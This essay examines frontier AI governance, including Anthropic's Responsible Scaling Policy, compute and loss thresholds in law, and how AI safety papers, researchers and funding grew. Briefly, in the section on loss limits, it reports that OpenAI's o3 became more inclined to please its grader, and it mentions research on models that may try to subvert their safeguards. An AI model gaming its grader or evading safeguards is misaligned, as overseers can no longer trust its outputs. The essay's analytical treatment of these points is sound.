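A test for a biological threat usually can't involve a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The model's contribution is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Such trials need a lot of people. If 10 of 50 novices succeed alone and 15 of 50 succeed with help, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the model might be giving substantial help or none.

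A model can also score low because of how it was tested. Someone who tested a large model in 2021 without asking it to reason step by step would have underestimated it, and nobody knows which techniques people will discover after a model's release. So a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than it can show that it lacks one.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

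In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels and tied safeguards to the results of such tests. If tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to tighten security and limits on use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

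Anthropic based its testing schedule directly on the scaling laws. It was to test its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. The tests were also meant to be cautious enough that a model that passed would still be safe with six times as much effective compute, so that models would not become dangerous between rounds of testing. This approach assumes that dangerous abilities grow predictably with compute.

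A year later Anthropic (2026), in a version history that it still updates, admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It said that current techniques couldn't predict this with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough guesses instead. It also reported that one round of testing was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The missing margin matters far more than the trivial delay, because without it a passed test is weak evidence about the next model.

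Anthropic changed both the thresholds and the safeguards in later versions of its policy. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. On May 14 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

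By February 2026 the tests were becoming less conclusive. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said this was becoming harder to establish and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 drops the unconditional promise to pause and relies on a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports covering all the models Anthropic has deployed. An April update says that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

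The argument for the change is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. The old safety levels are now in another appendix. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the original promise was valuable because it would bind the company when keeping it became difficult.

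The new policy does give outsiders more to examine. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an early example of outside scrutiny. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the report under review relied substantially on evidence the public can't see.

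The research threshold may matter soon. The April update defines it as AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold in November 2026. If the two baselines are comparable, the company was already close to the threshold.

Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wants frontier AI development to slow down. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put independent evaluators inside companies, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development.

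### Scaling laws become law

Legislators needed a rule for deciding which models deserve this attention before anyone had tested them. Training compute was the natural choice because developers know it in advance and a model's loss falls predictably as compute increases. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Under the rule of 20 training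 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have about 290 billion parameters, and one trained with 10²⁶ would have about 910 billion. The EU threshold is about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

SB 53 leaves most of the technical decisions to the companies. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework of the kind Anthropic pioneered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while rules written too late may not prevent the harm. The law therefore starts by making companies produce evidence and giving the government some means of checking it. *Trust but Verify* concedes that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, and warns that the law isn't ready for AI that fully automates AI research.

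People objected to compute thresholds from the start. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold.

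### Kaplan's statement

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, gave the critics their best evidence. Kaplan, who was first author on the original scaling-law paper, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish. Another commenter replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

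Some of the most capable models in the world therefore fall below the compute threshold that California set to cover them. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the law's duties apply mostly to frontier models, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models seem not to qualify. Anthropic's own policy covers them anyway, but a company less interested in safety could deliberately stay below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold holds up better, though Kaplan said that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations without specifying how much less.

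A fixed threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. If an ability needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same ability will need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by October 2026, which is below the EU's threshold too. At the faster estimate of sixfold a year, it will need less than 5 × 10²³.

This is a serious problem for international agreements that would rely on inspecting data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations over the same period takes about 1,100 chips, which are much easier to hide. backslashN notes that one proposed agreement would have let researchers publish new algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching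 every cluster large enough to use them dangerously.

### What defenders of compute rules answer

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter, without claiming that compute measures danger. Under their proposal, compute determines which models are tested, and the test results determine what safeguards a model needs. If a threshold misses models that should be tested, regulators could lower it every year.

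Lowering the compute threshold has drawbacks. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on November 30 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He said it would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, because leading models used about 100 times as much compute. Kaplan's statement four days later undercuts that comparison, since many leading models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. But the concern about small developers grows each time the threshold is lowered, because more of them can afford enough compute to cross it.

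A better answer is to count a company's total compute. Finding an efficient way to train a model takes many experiments, which need chips even if the final run is modest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but the gap is large enough to show that a single run reveals little about a company.

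Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case with a simple model that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the equation Tadepalli uses, quadrupling the compute for experiments makes progress about 1.9 times as fast with the same researchers, human or AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that METR's estimate attributed some of the effect of that extra compute to AI. His correction cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than half, and he concludes that regulators should limit research compute. The equation's exponents are guesses, though he says the main result doesn't depend on its exact form. Kaplan's article partly supports him, since it attributes most of the recent gains to algorithms but still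 calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Regulators would find total research compute harder to check than the compute used in one training run, because they would have to separate experiments from customer traffic on the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI's actions.

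### Limits on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies set thresholds on loss, the quantity the scaling laws were meant to predict. They would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A limit on loss would cover progress from better algorithms as well as from more compute, so the threshold wouldn't need lowering every year.

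METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examines the published losses of 13 OpenAI models on a set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs might have missed this acceleration.

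Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think that limiting pre-training perplexity would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing AI down (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They worry that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a high loss, but it could still be extremely capable.

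Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after the first stage of training, which Kaplan counts among its drawbacks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic is concerned that companies held to a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, the stage in which o3 had become more inclined to please its grader.

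## What publications, grants and hiring show

The well-documented decisions of MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic may not represent the whole field. Conference papers, jobs and grants cover many more people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences focus on machine learning, three on language technology and three on AI ethics.

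A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. Safety here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and gave each of the others a topic. (The row for 2021 and 2022 follows by subtraction.)

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
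|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share grew 13-fold, but very little of that growth came in the first two years after GPT-3. Papers usually appear several months to a year after the work starts, so most of the work behind the 2024 jump probably began after ChatGPT came out and after Meta released its first Llama models in early 2023. The Llama models gave university researchers capable language models they could run and modify themselves. The counts don't show how much each release contributed to the growth.

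Some of the growth comes from Silva's definitions, which count an attack on a narrow image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models would therefore look like a newcomer to safety. But the definitions can't account for most of the increase. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness together make up 549 of the safety papers. Even if all 549 dated from 2025, removing them would leave 733 that year, more than 20 times the total for 2020.

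A broader definition of safety would make a bigger difference. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, and counted robustness and similar work as safety. Of 1,882 papers that they counted as safety, Silva's first pass counted only 27%. By Roytburg and Miller's definition, the field was already sizeable in 2020, so it presumably grew less steeply.

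OpenAI's own vocabulary changed sooner. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles on the company's website. "Alignment" appeared 4 times in 2021 and 57 times in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only about a month before the end of 2022. "Safe" and related words fell from 121 in 2019 to 27 in 2020, the year of GPT-3, then rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023. These are raw counts, so they rise whenever OpenAI publishes more. They also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" peaked in 2017, probably because a "policy" in reinforcement learning is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

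### Did researchers abandon theory?

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of agent foundations papers does not appear to have collapsed.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 6 | 8 |
| Interpretability | 19 | about 417 |
| Attacks, safeguards, alignment training and evaluations | 6 | about 770 |

With only 34 safety papers in 2020, one theory paper more or less changes theory's share that year by three points. Silva marks the shares from such small years as unstable. There were 37 theory papers over all six years, including 23 in the middle four, or about six a year. The number of theory papers per year hardly changed while the rest of the field grew. Interpretability's share also fell, from 56% to 33%, while the number of papers rose more than twentyfold.

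Empirical work outgrew theoretical work, but researchers didn't abandon it. Agent foundations still fell by about half as a share of all accepted papers, because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

These figures also miss most of what MIRI did. It published largely on its own website and on internet forums, which Silva's data leave out along with workshops, journals and preprints, so the end of MIRI's theory team would barely show up.

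*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers some of the missing work, because its compilers went through a year of alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts. It lists 10 pieces of work under agent foundations, 10 on natural abstractions, 6 from Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, 5 on the kind of explanation ARC is looking for, and 4 on agents that build or modify successors, the subject of the Löbian obstacle. The total is 35, compared with 8 theory papers at the conferences. Theory is still a small part of the work covered, since the review also lists 57 pieces on red-teaming and 44 on one family of interpretability tools.

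The review's lists are selective. Its compilers spent about two hours on each topic, and a reader found that the titles of three entries for one research group were made up. But the forums clearly publish work that the conferences don't. The review has 22 entries for 2025 alone on AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert their safeguards, while Silva found two conference papers on it across six years.

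### People and organisations

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author estimated that 400 people did so in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. The table adds up the technical researchers by topic.

| Topic | Researchers | Examples, with starting year |
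|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly empirical | about 210 | Google DeepMind (2010), FAR.AI (2022), LawZero (2025) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (2021), Goodfire (2024), Transluce (2024) |
| Evaluations | 100 | METR, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute (all 2023) |
| Language-model safety | 82 | OpenAI (2016), EleutherAI (2020) |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) |
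| AI security | 21 | Gray Swan AI (2024), Palisade Research (2024) |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (2021), Luthien (2024) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | CORAL (2017), Dovetail Research (2022), Orthogonal (2023) |

The breakdown by topic is rough because each organisation is assigned only one topic. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers therefore count under interpretability, and the four people at ARC have a separate category for theory. The first row also counts Apart Research twice. But the figure for evaluations agrees with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, which estimated that more than 100 people were doing that work.

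Without the duplicate, 53 of the 69 technical organisations date from 2021 or later. Eleven started between 2016 and 2020, and 23 started in 2021 and 2022. The 23 include Anthropic, Redwood and ARC, as well as the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Conjecture and Epoch AI. The increase in new organisations therefore began after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, about two years before the jump in conference papers. After ChatGPT, another 10 organisations started in 2023 and 15 in 2024.

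The list was drawn up in 2025, so it probably misses some groups that opened and closed in the 2010s. Some dates also look wrong. For example, it dates David Krueger's group at Cambridge to 2016, several years before he became an AI professor. Neither problem seems large enough to create a fivefold rise in the yearly rate.

Theory looks weaker by headcount than by publications. The listed agent-foundations groups had 12 researchers in 2020, 10 at MIRI and 2 at CORAL. By 2025 MIRI's team was gone, and two small new groups had brought the total to 8. The list leaves out former MIRI researchers who continued independently, so the real drop may be smaller.

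*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical researchers has grown by 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. One reader recalled at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, while the analysis estimates about 50.

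Even so, the number of safety papers grew much faster than headcount. It became 38 times as large in five years, while a workforce growing 21% a year becomes 2.6 times as large. Most of the new papers must have come from people outside these organisations, such as university researchers who would say they study language models. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university also objected that the headcount misses such people, and expected the undercounting to outweigh any overcounting.

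The headcount also leaves out a large group in industry, and includes only 15 people at OpenAI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on nudging models towards better behaviour by adjusting their outputs, mostly in the teams that turn a raw text predictor into a product. Whether the uncounted people belong to AI safety depends on the definition. Many use methods descended from Christiano's robot experiments, but someone can train a chatbot to follow instructions without thinking about catastrophe.

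### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was already spending heavily on AI safety before the scaling papers. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. It granted about $43 million for technical safety in 2017 and about $80 million in 2021.

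*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the foundation's 2024 grants at $63.6 million, out of $111.2 million from all the main sources. That was less than in 2021, even though AI had become far more prominent. Yearly totals are noisy because the foundation records multi-year grants all at once. It may also have become more cautious. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka claims that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, grew more worried about his reputation around 2023, and that staff could then fund only projects whose reputational risk was obviously low. The hosts warn that the episode gives one side of the story.

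The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, was briefly a rival funder. In 2022 it gave between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety, depending on which grants count, including several million dollars for Redwood. FTX collapsed that November, and some grantees had to give money back. The grants came after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, but the money came from a boom in cryptocurrency.

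The big increase is recent. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), many of which are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion, including other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
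| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |

Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety, security and training people for the field is $351 million. This is more than five times the estimate for 2024, but it covers a wider range of work. The bulletin's headline number, $409 million, combines two funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general. Figures for the same funder can also differ. The 2024 overview gives SFF's total for that year as $19.9 million, while SFF's own chart shows $41 million. As of November 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

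The largest grants to single organisations go mainly to empirical work. Coefficient Giving has promised Redwood more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI, which had about 15 researchers in the headcount, won more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Theory gets much less: a fund for research on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and divided $132,000 among eight of them.

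Governments started funding AI safety research after ChatGPT's release. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The institute's Alignment Project now pools more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and company sources, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the backers. The US National Science Foundation contributed about $10 million to safety research in 2024.

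### Did long timelines control the grants?

A foundation that provides more than half of a field's money can influence what people study, so its beliefs about AI matter. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky said that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI to be 30 or more years away and put the chance of ruin below 10%. He said these views had controlled the funding, and he invited people to refute his account.

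His examples were Cotra's biological anchors and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that put the risk at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant depended on views like these. Evidence that some staff had privately disagreed wouldn't change his mind. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AGI sooner and feared it more had been able to direct large sums.

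In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were a fair summary of the foundation's position in about 2020. But the researcher doubted that this had much effect on technical grants, because people prefer to work on the cases they can most easily influence, where AI comes early and is dangerous. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and that this was an important reason for giving the cause such high priority.

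A rough calculation shows why a funder might prepare for early AGI even while thinking it unlikely. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of coming early, and work is ten times as valuable if it does, which was Christiano's guess in 2016. The early case then has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the late case 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half the expected value of a grant comes from the early case. We therefore can't tell from a median forecast of 2050 whether a foundation was paying people to prepare for early or late AGI.

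Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that grantees would know what their funder wanted to hear, and that people paid to study a remote possibility "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good. The former grantee remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to say what the foundation believed about some question, so that researchers wouldn't tailor their views to it. The foundation deserves credit for that, but anyone could still learn about its views from its published reports.

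He seems to have been largely wrong about Oxford. In 2017, Toby Ord asked several colleagues at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for their timelines. The median dates, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines that year, partly because they expected scaling to work. So some people close to the field had short timelines more than two years before the first scaling-law paper, though we can't infer from their beliefs what Open Philanthropy acted on.

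Matthew Barnett disputed that Cotra's forecast had failed. Her report estimated when AI would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, and he still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for that.

Long timelines are an unlikely reason for the field's move away from theory, because they give slow research more time to produce results. Concern about reputation is a more plausible reason. A commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. The commenter added that the foundation had considered between $0.5 million and $1.5 million for one early grant and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger one would send. Yet in early 2020 it gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Nobody in the discussion showed, grant by grant, which beliefs had led to the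 funding decisions, so the argument about control remains open.

### Other explanations for the shift

David Krueger thinks most AI researchers took up alignment because it helped get models like GPT-3 to do what people asked. He says few were drawn to it at first by curiosity or fear of extinction. He remembers a time when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. From 2021 on, he also met more and more colleagues who were frightened by how well the models worked.

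The mix of conference papers fits this account fairly well. Papers on attacks, safeguards, alignment training and evaluations grew fastest, and a company selling a chatbot can use most of that work. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability fits less well. It is the largest topic, with 761 papers, but it has had far fewer obvious uses in products, so researchers' curiosity may have mattered more than Krueger allows.

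Scaling made language models useful, so explaining the research by their usefulness, as Krueger does, still gives scaling a role. The competing explanation is that researchers read the scaling papers, shortened their timelines and changed their plans. Krueger's explanation looks better for most conference papers. It works less well for the organisations of 2021 and 2022, many of which set out to prevent catastrophes and had no product to sell.

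The supply of jobs probably strengthened the shift once it had begun. The 2025 list had 8 positions in agent foundations and several hundred in experimental work, and fellowship programmes now train roughly 2,000 people a year, who then need jobs. But companies and funders had to decide to create those jobs, so the supply of jobs can't explain why the shift began. It also can't explain much of the growth in papers by people who already had university posts.

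The field's culture is another possible explanation. Silva draws on a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and co-workers, which describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a close network of people who share concerns, methods and funders. The field developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary. In such a network, a few respected people and one large funder could quickly redirect a good deal of work, whether or not the evidence justified it. Many organisations appeared suddenly in 2021 and 2022, which is consistent with this explanation but would also be expected if many people had independently drawn the same conclusion from GPT-3.

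Silva and co-author Serena Oduro think this culture also determines whose safety counts. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of the difference arises because the definitions put most research on discrimination under ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers about race, whichever class they were in, and found only 3 that described racial harm as a safety problem. The share of papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7% as safety research grew.

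They were surprised by how few papers dealt with catastrophic risk, given how central it is to the community that Ahmed and co-workers describe. A likely reason is that most people who now publish safety papers at these conferences never belonged to that community.
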